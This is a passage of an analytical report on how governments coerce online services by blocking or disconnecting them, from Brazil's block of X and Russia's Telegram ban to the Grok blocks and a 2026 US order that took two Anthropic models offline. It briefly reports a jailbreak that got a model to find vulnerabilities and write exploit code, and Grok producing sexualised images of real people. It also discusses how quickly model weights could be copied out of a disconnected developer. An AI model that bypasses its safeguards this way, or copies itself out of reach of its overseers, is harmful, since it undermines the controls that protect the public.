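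The final terms favored the court. ABC News' *Brazil judge makes new requests to allow X to be reinstated* reports that Moraes accepted the new representative but fined her 300,000 reais and the company another 10 million, equal to two days at the new daily rate. These fines and the money he had already taken total 28.65 million reais, which roughly matches the €4.7 million in fines that The News' *Supremo brasileiro autoriza regresso imediato da rede social X ao Brasil* says X paid. Since the August order required X to obey every earlier ruling, the court must also have been satisfied about the accounts.

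On 9 October Anatel began telling providers to restore access, and again left the technical steps to each provider. OONI's measurements show X accessible again on 11 October, about six weeks after the block began.

Brazil had a strong position because X stood to lose more from being blocked than from complying. Brazil was among X's biggest markets by X's own count, and X was struggling to keep advertisers. Brazilians could use other social networks, so X had little reason to expect the court to give in first. Complying was also a modest burden. Moraes's order includes a remark by Brazil's prosecutor general, who cited a press report that Musk had carried out hundreds of removal orders from India and Turkey without complaint. X could evidently accept such orders. It objected to this judge, or to Brazil's politics, and dropped that objection after a few weeks offline.

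### Russia's failure with Telegram

Russia had a similar problem with shared addresses in 2018, on a much larger scale and without a cooperative provider like Cloudflare. Telegram, a messaging service founded by the Russian entrepreneur Pavel Durov, refused to give the Russian security services access to users' encrypted messages. On 16 April the regulator Roskomnadzor began enforcing a court-ordered ban.

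Providers first blocked Telegram's own IP addresses. When Telegram moved its traffic to Amazon's cloud, Roskomnadzor blocked hundreds of thousands of Amazon's addresses, and later more than a million of Google's. By the second day the total was almost 16 million, according to Meduza's *Russia's federal censor blocks millions of IP addresses in crackdown on Telegram* (2018), but many Russians could still use Telegram. The Moscow Times' *Amazon, Google Still Uncooperative in Telegram Ban, Says Russian Regulator* (2018) put the total at almost 18 million on 26 April.

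Cloud companies rent the same pool of addresses to everyone, so the block hit many businesses that had nothing to do with Telegram. Meduza's *The damage done* (2018) collected dozens of examples. People could not buy movie tickets online, a dentist could not scan a patient's teeth, and language schools and car dealers said their web services had gone down. Roskomnadzor denied that its blocks were responsible. But a week earlier its head, Alexander Zharov, had told the newspaper *Izvestia* that it had blocked entire networks, some with more than half a million addresses belonging to law-abiding companies, Courthouse News reported.

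Zharov also asked Apple and Google to remove Telegram from their app stores, and the regulator complained that its contacts with Amazon had produced no results, "perhaps for political reasons". Durov offered to pay people in bitcoin to run proxy servers, which relay traffic past a block, and said he would spend millions of dollars on the effort. Fortune (2018) quotes his claim that Telegram remained available to most people in Russia. He had reason to exaggerate, but Meduza's reporting is consistent with his claim.

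Russia dropped the ban in June 2020, and as far as is publicly known, Telegram had never handed over what the security services wanted. The threat was weak because so many people could still use Telegram during the block that it lost little by refusing. Complying would have hurt it far more, because a messenger that advertises its privacy can't give one government access to private messages without alarming its users everywhere. An approved list like Iran's would have stopped Telegram from moving to new addresses, but it would also have disrupted much more of the Russian economy than the block did.

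By July 2026, eight years later, Russia was again restricting Telegram. That month its Federal Security Service charged Durov in absentia with aiding terrorism, and the authorities put him on an international wanted list, according to Litvinova, in *Russia accuses Telegram CEO Pavel Durov of aiding terrorism*. RFE/RL connects the pressure on the app to the parliamentary elections due in September, in *Russia Designates Telegram Founder Pavel Durov As A 'Terrorist'*. An expert told RIA Novosti that the charges might lead to tighter restrictions, in *Ограничения против Telegram могут быть усилены, считает эксперт* (2026). Kommersant counts 16 countries that have limited access to Telegram at some point, in *Какие претензии предъявляли к Telegram в России и за рубежом* (2026). Russia has better filtering equipment than it had in 2018, but it is again pursuing Durov, who lives abroad, as well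 as restricting the app's traffic.

### Three countries block Grok

The January 2026 blocks are more relevant to AI developers because they targeted an AI service. Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, is available through its own app and website or through an account on X. Users had found that it would edit photographs of real people, including children, into nude or nearly nude images.

Indonesia became the first country to block Grok on 10 January, citing a "serious violation of human rights and dignity" (Nangoy, 2026, *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok*). Malaysia followed a day later, after sending warning notices to X Corp, the company behind the social network, on 3 January and to xAI on 8 January. In a commentary, RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that the existing safeguards depended largely on users reporting images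 after someone had made them. On 13 January Malaysia also announced legal action against both companies (LexisNexis, 2026, *Grok AI issue*).

The Philippines ordered its block on 16 January, relying in part on a 2009 law against child pornography. BitPinas' *CICC to Lift Ban on Grok AI* (2026) reports that the telecom regulator had Grok blocked nationwide within 24 hours. Providers can easily filter a service with a few well-known domain names, at least if its operator doesn't try to evade the block.

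| Country | Start | End | What the government accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | 1 February | A written commitment from X Corp, with access open to review at any time |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | X's confirmation that it had put the required safeguards in place |
| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January | A pledge to remove image manipulation, and a technical assessment |

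An access provider using this kind of filter can see that a customer is connecting to Grok's own website and refuse the connection. But when the customer opens X and asks the Grok account there to edit a picture, the provider sees only an encrypted connection to X. To stop that, a government must block all of X or persuade the company to switch off the feature. None of the three governments blocked X, although many of the images were circulating there. Malaysia's regulator described its measure as a restriction on the Grok application on X, but it is unclear how much of Grok the measure stopped there. Users could also get around the block with a VPN.

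The governments were therefore depending on xAI to act, and the blocks mainly showed that they were serious. Brazil wanted to deprive X of its Brazilian audience, whereas Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked only Grok and let X keep its users there.

### What xAI changed, and why

xAI made two kinds of change. It said it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis, and that this applied worldwide. It also promised restrictions by location, so that Grok would refuse certain images in countries where they were illegal. FEU Advocate's *PH restores Grok access after ban over AI-generated sexual content* gives the text of the statement. NTD's *Philippines to End Ban on X's AI Chatbot Grok* (2026) dates the limits on image editing to the week before 21 January, which puts them after the first two blocks and at about the same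 time as the third.

The scope of xAI's changes to Grok suggests that the company was worried mostly about larger markets, or about its reputation in general. xAI could restrict Grok country by country, so if it had only wanted to get back into Indonesia and Malaysia, it could have changed Grok only there. Instead, it made the main change everywhere. The timing is weaker evidence. It fits the idea that the blocks prompted the changes, but regulators from Europe to Asia were opening inquiries into the same images that month, according to PhilSTAR Life, and Britain and the European Union could impose much larger fines on X than any of the three Southeast Asian governments.

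The blocks are a more plausible cause of the local concessions. The Philippine cybercrime agency said that xAI, Grok's developer, had contacted it and promised a version for the Philippines without the image-manipulation features. xAI probably would not have offered this to one country within five days if the block had not concerned it. In Indonesia, X Corp sent the minister a letter that, according to MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026), described stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features and procedures for responding to incidents. Malaysia secured a meeting with X's representatives on 21 January, after its notices had failed for more than two weeks to get what it wanted.

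The governments mostly had to rely on the company's assurances about its safeguards. Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026) reports that several Philippine agencies ran a technical assessment before the ban ended, but a review that took at most five days can't have been very thorough. Malaysia's regulator lifted its restriction once X had "confirmed" the safeguards, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law* quotes an Indonesian official who stressed that restored access was conditional and that the ministry could reassess it at any time.

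That may be enough when the demand concerns images, because anyone with an account can ask Grok for a picture and see whether it refuses. If a government demanded that a developer stop a line of research inside a data center, it would find compliance much harder to check. The government would not know when to lift the block, and the developer might doubt that complying would end it.

### Servers out of reach

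Italy had tried something similar in the spring of 2023, when its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to Italian users itself, so no carrier had to filter anything. It reopened the service about four weeks later with clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. The order went to the developer, like the US order of June 2026 that took two Anthropic models offline, but the Italian authority was dealing with a foreign company and could only affect service in Italy.

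Brazil and the three countries that blocked Grok likewise closed only their own markets, and the data centers abroad kept running. X's users in other countries kept posting, and xAI could have kept training new models throughout the blocks.

This limits what a government can gain by blocking a service. The hypothetical developer would lose $100 million for each day fully offline and $5 billion by complying. If it earns 2% of its sales in one country, a complete block there costs it $2 million a day, and the block would have to last 2,500 days, or almost seven years, before complying became cheaper. X and xAI gave way within weeks because the demands were cheap to meet. Several governments can raise the cost by blocking a service together, and each may find it easier to act after another has. Malaysia blocked Grok a day after Indonesia did. But even a large group of small markets might not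 sway a developer that thinks its future depends on the activity they want it to stop.

A developer would lose far more business from a block by its home country if most of its customers lived there. American access providers could in principle filter an American AI service just as Brazilian ones filtered X, but foreign customers could still reach the data center, and so could its own staff if they connected over other links. The United States would also have less need to use such a filter to coerce an American developer, because the developer's executives, bank accounts and buildings are mostly in the country. Brazil had to block X for weeks before the company named someone there whom the court could hold responsible.

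## Disconnecting a single American hosting company: McColo in 2008 and 3FN in 2009

A government can try to cut off servers in its own territory from the whole world at once, which Brazil could not do to X. The closest American precedents are McColo and 3FN, two companies that rented out servers and internet connections from San Jose, California. McColo went offline in November 2008 because its carriers chose to drop it, and 3FN followed in June 2009 because a federal court ordered its carriers and data centers to disconnect it.

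### McColo's carriers drop it

McColo's servers stood in an office tower in downtown San Jose, but whoever controlled the company was in Moscow, according to the anti-spam group Spamhaus in *Another one bytes the dust*. Its customers included the owners of several botnets, which are networks of ordinary computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. McColo's servers sent spam instructions to hundreds of thousands of infected machines around the world, but sent little of the spam themselves.

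Security researchers had been documenting this for about two years. In Computerworld's *Hosting firm shutdown forces botnets to relocate* (2008), Paul Ferguson of the security company Trend Micro complained that when McColo responded at all, it played a "shell game", perhaps changing the address of one site. On Monday 10 November, the *Washington Post* reporter Brian Krebs sent the evidence to the companies that handled more than 90% of McColo's connection, according to an article that Ferguson forwarded to other engineers in *McColo* (2008). The mail-security firm IronPort, quoted in Computerworld's *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered* (2008), said McColo went offline at 1:30 p.m. Pacific time the next day. Its two main carriers, Hurricane Electric and Global Crossing, had withdrawn service.

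McColo's carriers did not need a court order to disconnect it, because a carrier can normally drop a customer for breaking its terms of use. eWeek's *McColo Shutdown Strands Tons of Zombies* reports that the security company FireEye said McColo had done so. In *How Can So Much Spam Come From One Place?* (Krebs, 2008), Hurricane Electric's director of infrastructure said that his company had seen "no compelling overall picture" before the *Post* contacted it, and that privacy law stopped it from reading customers' traffic. John Bambenek of the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks, doubted that either carrier had been unaware of the problem. The prospect of bad publicity probably explains in part why the carriers acted so quickly.

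Prosecutors had made no progress against McColo. A federal official told Krebs that it had proven hard to build a case that would convince a jury of the company's complicity. Bambenek (2008) explains in *McColo* that this was because the company hosted other people's malicious software and chose to ignore it, and a law against hosting such tools might also apply to the ones that security professionals use.

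### How far spam fell, and for how long

On the first evening, IronPort estimated that spam had fallen by roughly 66%, according to *Host of Internet Spam Groups is Cut Off* (Krebs, 2008). IronPort told Computerworld "more than 40%" a day later and 58% the day after that. Spamhaus counted about 60% fewer attempts to deliver spam. Other estimates ran from 5% to 90%, and Spamhaus had a good explanation for the low ones. Many mail systems refuse messages from known infected machines before counting them, so the owners of those systems had never seen most of the spam that stopped.

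Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, checked the claims that spam fell against seven weeks of mail at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers, and found a sharp drop there too. On some days before the cut, the provider rejected as many as 900,000 messages to nonexistent addresses. Afterwards it rejected about 50,000 a day.

The recovery is harder to date. On 26 November, Symantec and MessageLabs said spam had returned to two-thirds of its old level after an initial fall of 65%, according to Scoop's *Spam Levels Rise Again, Post-McColo* (2008). The security firm Marshal saw a slower rebound. In December it found spam at about 40% of September's volume, double the late-November level, according to eWeek's *Mega-D Botnet on the Comeback*. This implies that late-November spam was around 20% of September's volume, far below Symantec's figure for that week.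 The firms monitored different customers' mail and used different baselines, so neither figure reliably measures worldwide spam, but they all found that spammers were recovering within weeks.

### The path nobody had cut

On Saturday 15 November McColo came back online with the same servers, addresses and building. In *McColo*, a thread on the mailing list of North American network operators, Ferguson asked whether anyone was awake at Telia, a Swedish carrier also called TeliaSonera. Kirk (2008) explains in *Dodgy ISP McColo briefly comes online, updates botnet* that McColo had connected to Telia's router in San Jose.

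Sources disagree about how McColo got this link. Techdirt's *Spammers Trying To Regain Control Over Cut Off Spam Bots* (2008) attributes it to an old agreement between the two companies, which would make it a forgotten backup. Spamhaus says McColo had just found a bandwidth reseller, Giglinx, that presumably hadn't heard the news. Spamhaus's account is more specific, but the evidence doesn't show which is right. Either way, engineers could not have found the link by looking at the routes in use on the day of the cut, because routing data doesn't show dormant contracts or future sales.

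Telia cut McColo off again within hours of receiving complaints. A researcher at the security firm Sophos told Softpedia that this was too late to stop the owners of the Rustock botnet from moving some of their control servers to Russia. FireEye estimated that the owners regained control of 10,000 to 15,000 of about 100,000 infected machines. They needed the old servers only long enough to tell the machines where to find the new ones.

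After Telia acted, Ferguson posted an automated report, the usual check, which wrongly listed McColo's network as no longer announced. Künzler (2008), in *McColo*, replied that his network in Switzerland was still receiving McColo's routes through Any2, an internet exchange in Los Angeles. The exchange ran a route server, which passes each member's announcements on to the others, and McColo was apparently still connected although it was no longer on the list of members. Künzler filtered out the routes and suggested that the exchange's operator disconnect McColo. Only other members could have used this path, and the remaining routes don't prove that any traffic flowed.

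The carriers' decision also left the infected computers untouched. Srizbi, which by one estimate sent 40% of the world's spam, had about 500,000 of them, and its creators had planned for the loss of their control servers. The Register's *Srizbi spam botnet in failed resurrection* (2008) describes how each machine, on losing its controller, computed a list of random-looking domain names and tried them until one answered. FireEye worked out the same names and bought them before the criminals could, until it could no longer afford to. The botnet's owners then registered some names and set up servers in Estonia. Some 100,000 machines could connect for about 13 hours before Estonia took the servers down. A government that disconnected an AI developer to contain its models would have a similar problem with any copy already running on someone else's computers.

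Spamhaus says that many of McColo's control servers had moved there from Atrivo, another American host, which carriers had dropped one after another in September 2008. One of those carriers, BandCon, had been serving Atrivo for only about a week, according to *Bandcon (apparently?) no longer providing service to Atrivo / Intercage*.

### The court order against 3FN

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, sued 3FN under its legal name, Pricewert LLC. According to *FTC shuts allegedly rogue Internet provider* (Robertson, 2009), the FTC alleged in its complaint that Pricewert was an Oregon shell company that "overseas criminals" ran from Belize with servers in Silicon Valley. The FTC accused it of hosting child pornography, spyware and botnet controllers, and of helping to run botnets.

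Section 5(a) of the FTC Act prohibits unfair business practices, and section 13(b) lets the FTC ask a court to stop them without convincing a jury that anyone has committed a crime. The agency argued that 3FN's conduct was unfair because it caused consumers substantial injury (FTC, 2009). To get a temporary order, it had to show only that it would probably win and that waiting would do irreparable harm.

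The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Ex Parte Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* (2009) carries the time 4:10 p.m. on 2 June. It gave different instructions to two kinds of company:

- Data centers had to disconnect 3FN's computers "from the Internet and all other networks", secure the area around them and suspend 3FN's access passes.
- Carriers had to deny 3FN any connection, suspend the addresses they had assigned to it and not give those addresses to anyone else.

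Both had to act immediately and without telling 3FN. Government agents could enter their premises to check that they had done so.

The FTC had not sued any of these companies. The order applied to them through a rule that an injunction also binds people who knowingly work with the defendant. It defined any carrier or data center that kept serving 3FN after learning of the order as one of 3FN's representatives, so a company that did so risked violating the order itself. This is convenient for a government, which doesn't need a complete list of carriers when it goes to court and can serve the same order on others as it finds them. But a carrier isn't bound until it learns of the order, so someone still has to find its connection to the host.

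The court gave 3FN no warning because the FTC's evidence suggested that 3FN would move the harmful material or tip off its clients. *US shuts 'criminal' internet service provider* (Menn, 2009) adds that criminal investigators wanted to seize 3FN's hardware and logs by surprise. Menn reports that the FTC acted within weeks of receiving its information and had never before shut down an internet provider in this way.

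The carriers and data centers complied, and 3FN's machines at three San Jose data centers went offline. The FTC announced the shutdown on Thursday 4 June.

### Customers who had done nothing wrong

More than 15,000 websites went down, according to FindLaw. Some belonged to lawful businesses. The court soon heard from them and, in response, told the FTC on 5 June to propose a remedy. One of these customers, Suren Ter-Saakov, said he and his company were losing thousands of dollars a day.

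The court kept 3FN offline. Its *Order Appointing Temporary Receiver* (15 June 2009) put an outside firm in charge of the servers and had the FTC pay the firm $25,000 to start work. Customers who wanted a copy of their data had to certify that they had no accessible backup, knew of nothing harmful in the data and would pay for the copying. They could then move their websites to another host, but the order did not provide for restoring them at 3FN.

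Customers filed 59 claims, the last of them on 7 July. By January 2010 all but three of these customers had recovered their data, according to the court's *Order on Motions for Default Judgment and for Appointment of Liquidating Receiver* (2010). Fifty-nine claims is a small number compared with 15,000 websites. Many owners may have had backups or reasons to avoid court, but the judge also worried that language barriers had kept some legitimate customers away. Ter-Saakov and another customer wanted to sue the FTC and its lawyers for unlawfully seizing their data and taking it without compensation. The court refused to let them join the case but allowed them to comment on the remedies.

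A man who called himself 3FN's representative offered to cooperate, but nobody appeared for the company at the hearing on 15 June, and it never answered the complaint. In January 2010, Judge Ronald Whyte still declined to order the payment of $2.16 million without better evidence. That sum was the FTC's estimate of 3FN's entire hosting revenue over at least six years. Whyte also questioned whether he had the power to have the company wound up. The case ended that April with a permanent ban on the illegal activities, a receiver instructed to sell 3FN's assets, and a judgment for $1.08 million, half of what the agency had sought, according to FTC (2010).

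There is much less evidence about 3FN's effect on spam than about McColo's. Robertson expected any benefit to be short-lived because criminals were good at getting back online. The aftermath of the McColo disconnection supported that expectation.

### Volunteers and courts

McColo's carriers acted within about a day of hearing from Krebs, while the FTC took weeks to prepare its case against 3FN. Once the court signed the order, the disconnection took no more than two days. Some network operators wondered why the agency had needed a judge, since 3FN's carriers had their own usage policies. In the thread to which Evron (2009) replied with *ftc shuts down a colo and ip provider*, the engineer Christopher Morrow suggested that carriers often receive no complaints they can use.

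The court order was also more thorough. McColo's carriers could end only their own service, so the company still had working servers and its own addresses, and it could look for another carrier. 3FN's data centers had to unplug the machines and lock up the area. After that, an overlooked link to Telia or to an exchange in Los Angeles would not have helped 3FN. Ordering a data center to disconnect the servers therefore deals with overlooked links better than any number of orders to carriers.

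McColo's carriers used a contractual right to disconnect it, so the state had nothing to prove and McColo's lawful customers had no judge to write to. A court ordered 3FN's disconnection, and most of the customers who asked the court for their data got it back. But the court heard them only after its order had taken their websites offline.

Voluntary action also depends on who the carriers are. A researcher quoted by Computerworld in 2008 doubted that carriers in other parts of the world would respond as McColo's carriers had. The security company Recorded Future (2025) found that the German carrier aurologic was providing transit to many high-risk hosts, including Aeza Group, which was already under sanctions.

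### A developer with lawyers

The FTC estimated that 3FN earned about $360,000 a year. The developer in the earlier example would lose that much in about five minutes offline. The developer's carriers would lose a large and respectable customer by disconnecting it, and it could sue them for breach of contract if they did so on an informal request. They would probably insist on a court order or an order under a statute, such as one that gives the president emergency powers over communications.

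A court could disconnect an AI developer only to stop a violation of the law. 3FN was allegedly helping criminals steal passwords, whereas a developer that refuses to pause its research may not be breaking any existing law. The developer could also send lawyers to the first hearing. The government might try to avoid that hearing by arguing that the developer, if warned, would copy its model abroad. A similar argument persuaded the court in 2009. If it worked again, the developer could be offline for a long time while it litigated. 3FN's case took ten months from the first order to the last, and the court never restored the connection.

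Customers would be a bigger obstacle to disconnecting an AI developer. The receiver could give 3FN's customers copies of their websites, but a business that has built its software around an AI model needs the model, and a receiver is unlikely to hand out the weights. Some customers could switch to a competitor, but the rest, possibly millions, would have much the same complaint as Ter-Saakov.

One disconnected host did have sympathetic customers. May First provided websites and email to more than 300 organizations. Hurricane Electric, one of the carriers that had dropped McColo, received a copyright complaint about material May First hosted, which May First called fair use. According to an operator's summary in *DMCA takedowns of networks*, Hurricane Electric disconnected the host anyway and restored the connection once May First agreed to move the material elsewhere. The coercion worked,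 probably because the demand was so easy to meet.

A missed path let McColo back online for hours, and one would matter more for an AI developer. A large developer has many more links and could do a lot of damage with one of them. A one-terabyte file, a plausible size for the weights of a large model, takes 80 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second link.

The government could avoid that risk by directing its order to the data center, as the FTC did. If the developer owns the building, however, agents might have to enter and disconnect the machines themselves. The wording of the 2009 order would also do more than cut off internet access. A large model is trained on chips in thousands of machines that constantly exchange data, so an order to disconnect each machine from "all other networks" would arguably stop the training as well. A government could copy that wording to stop the developer's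 research, but it would need a narrower order if it wanted only to cut off sales.

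## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer within hours, and most customers could not use them again until 1 July. The government sent its order to Anthropic and did not involve any carriers.

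### From release to recall and back

Anthropic released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity program.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. It led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to the White House, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

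The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It took effect immediately and required Anthropic to get a license before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

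Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily over the following days. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on the evening of 30 June, 18 days after Anthropic had pulled them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms the next day, but customers using it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait somewhat longer.

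### Why Americans lost access too

Lutnick's order restricted only foreigners, whom it defined by legal status rather than location. It covered a French engineer working in California on a temporary visa but not an American on holiday in Paris. Anthropic could have blocked connections from abroad, but the engineer would have kept access and the American would have lost it.

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An email address and a payment card don't show a customer's citizenship. The company could perhaps have asked people for passports, but the letter came on a Friday evening and the order was already in force, so there was no time. Since any mistake might have been a crime, the only safe course was to switch the models off for everyone.

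Companies may be better prepared for another such order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish users' nationality. If developers build such checks, a later order could apply to foreigners alone. That would do less harm in the United States, so the government could keep the order in force longer.

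All of Anthropic's other models stayed online, including Opus 4.8, which now answers requests that Fable 5's safeguards block. The company could also continue its research, because the order did not stop American employees from using either model or forbid anyone to train a new one. Foreign employees lost access to Mythos 5 until 26 June and to Fable 5 until 30 June. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) pointed out that keeping foreign employees away from a model might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix it.

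### What the government said

Lutnick wrote that there was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models or obtain them through diversion, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report carried by iTnews. Bloomberg's reporters, who also had a copy of the letter, wrote that Lutnick had given no basis for the restrictions. Both accounts can be true if Lutnick asserted the risk that the regulations require him to find but gave no evidence for it.

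The administration's allies publicly defended the order by citing the jailbreak. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the export control was a reluctant last resort. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

Anthropic described something much less serious. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Several less capable models also found them, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack.

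Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. But more than 80 security executives and experts, some from firms such as Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting its position. A person close to the company also told Reuters that Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before release and had received its approval. Sacks may still be right that Anthropic brushed off a request. The same person said the administration had contacted the company that Friday. If that was the first contact, Anthropic had at most a few hours to respond before the order arrived.

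Some observers suspected a political motive. In February Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. When the June order came, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Within weeks, however, it had asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Hostility to Anthropic may explain why the government acted so abruptly, but probably not the whole policy.

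### Is using a model an export?

Export law mostly deals with things that leave the country, such as chips and source code. But the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, also cover "deemed exports", in which releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The department can impose a license requirement on a single company by sending an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately, without the usual public consultation. It had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

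Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the government had a plausible legal framework. The model's weights fit it best because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees. The government could also treat dangerous answers as exports, since the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks.

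Most answers are harmless, so to justify cutting off every foreigner from every answer, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to stop the dangerous ones. Rozenshtein also thought it far from clear that using a model remotely is an export at all. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The House would have had little need for the bill if the law already covered such use.

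Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, one day before Bloomberg published the letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* came later and makes a stronger case against the order because it relies on the letter's wording. Lutnick invoked a rule about military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, to restrict people from every country. He also named the two models, not particular answers, as the controlled items, so the theory about dangerous answers does not fit the order.

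The essay mainly argues that using Fable 5 does not involve a "release" of technology, which a deemed export requires. A user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights, the architecture or the source code. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

The government's best reply is probably that access to a model gives away some of its technology if foreign laboratories can copy its abilities through distillation, which means training a rival model on many of its answers. Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories use distillation in this way. But people can also reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs, and the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. Distillation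 may well be easier than that reconstruction, which would weaken the comparison. Even so, it is hard to find support for the order in the regulations as they stood.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay published on 10 June that the government should be able to block models that present unacceptable risks. But the company objected to the process, which it said should be statutory, transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". It also argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, developers could hardly release anything new.

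On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with similar questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had skipped a legally required interagency and public notice process, whether other models had the same capability, and what criteria it would use to lift the restriction. The criteria matter for coercion because a developer that does not know what would end an order cannot estimate what complying would involve or how long refusal would keep its models offline.

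No court had settled the legal questions when the dispute ended. Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic had obeyed on the first evening, so the order worked in the short run, whether or not it was lawful.

### The cost to Anthropic and its customers

Anthropic warned in its prospectus, the document it filed to sell shares to the public, that the government could take similar action again and that this could cause "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The prospectus also mentions possible "material revenue losses", but in a passage about the dispute with the Pentagon. Press coverage of the prospectus gives no figure for sales lost in June.

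The direct loss was probably modest. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it, and they could return to the Anthropic model they had used the week before. Anthropic's growth slowed after the shutdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter, and calls this disappointing by the company's standards. He blames unpopular models, strong competition from OpenAI and Fable's rules on keeping customers' data, and does not mention the shutdown. Nearly all of the shutdown fell in the second quarter, so the third-quarter figure could show its effect only if it caused a lasting loss of trust.

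In June, FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, expected Fable 5 to return around 22 July and thought it might stay offline until the end of January 2027. It also lowered its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's stock market value from $750 billion to $627 billion, though its central estimate rose for unrelated reasons. The shutdown lasted about half as long as FutureSearch expected, but Anthropic had to decide how to respond without knowing that, when it was about to sell shares to the public.

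The order may also have affected companies that never received it. Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model, for fear that a similar order would cost it billions in revenue. If so, the government would gain some leverage over other developers without having to cut them off.

### Allies and the fear of being unplugged

The order came just before a G7 summit in France, and European politicians reacted quickly. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister who is running for president, wrote that a country which relies on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Axios reported that the loss had weakened allies' cyber capabilities. Some allies were already using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in critical systems, according to Just Security. Mythos 5 was only three days old, so they had presumably been using an earlier model, Mythos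 Preview, and it is unclear how much they lost.

The order showed that a dispute between Washington and an American company can cut Europeans off from an American model without warning and without their having a say. It was not a kill switch aimed at Europe, though. It covered the citizens of every country other than the United States, Americans lost the models as well, and Europeans could still use Anthropic's older ones. Lutnick demanded nothing from any European government.

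A week earlier, the White House had told its own agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system that American forces depend on. Other governments can draw the same conclusion about American suppliers. William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict controls encourage buyers to switch suppliers and other countries to develop alternatives, even inferior ones. His examples include communications satellites, encryption and semiconductors. Those shifts took longer than the 18-day shutdown, and Fortune noted that Europe had no real alternative of its own. A single short shutdown probably led few customers to switch, but repeated shutdowns would leave a government with fewer foreign customers to cut off.

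### What ended the order

Lutnick wrote in his letter of 26 June that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter allowed the approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Lutnick reserved the right to change the license requirements if circumstances changed, and the list of organizations at any time. Fable 5 remained under the original order for four more days.

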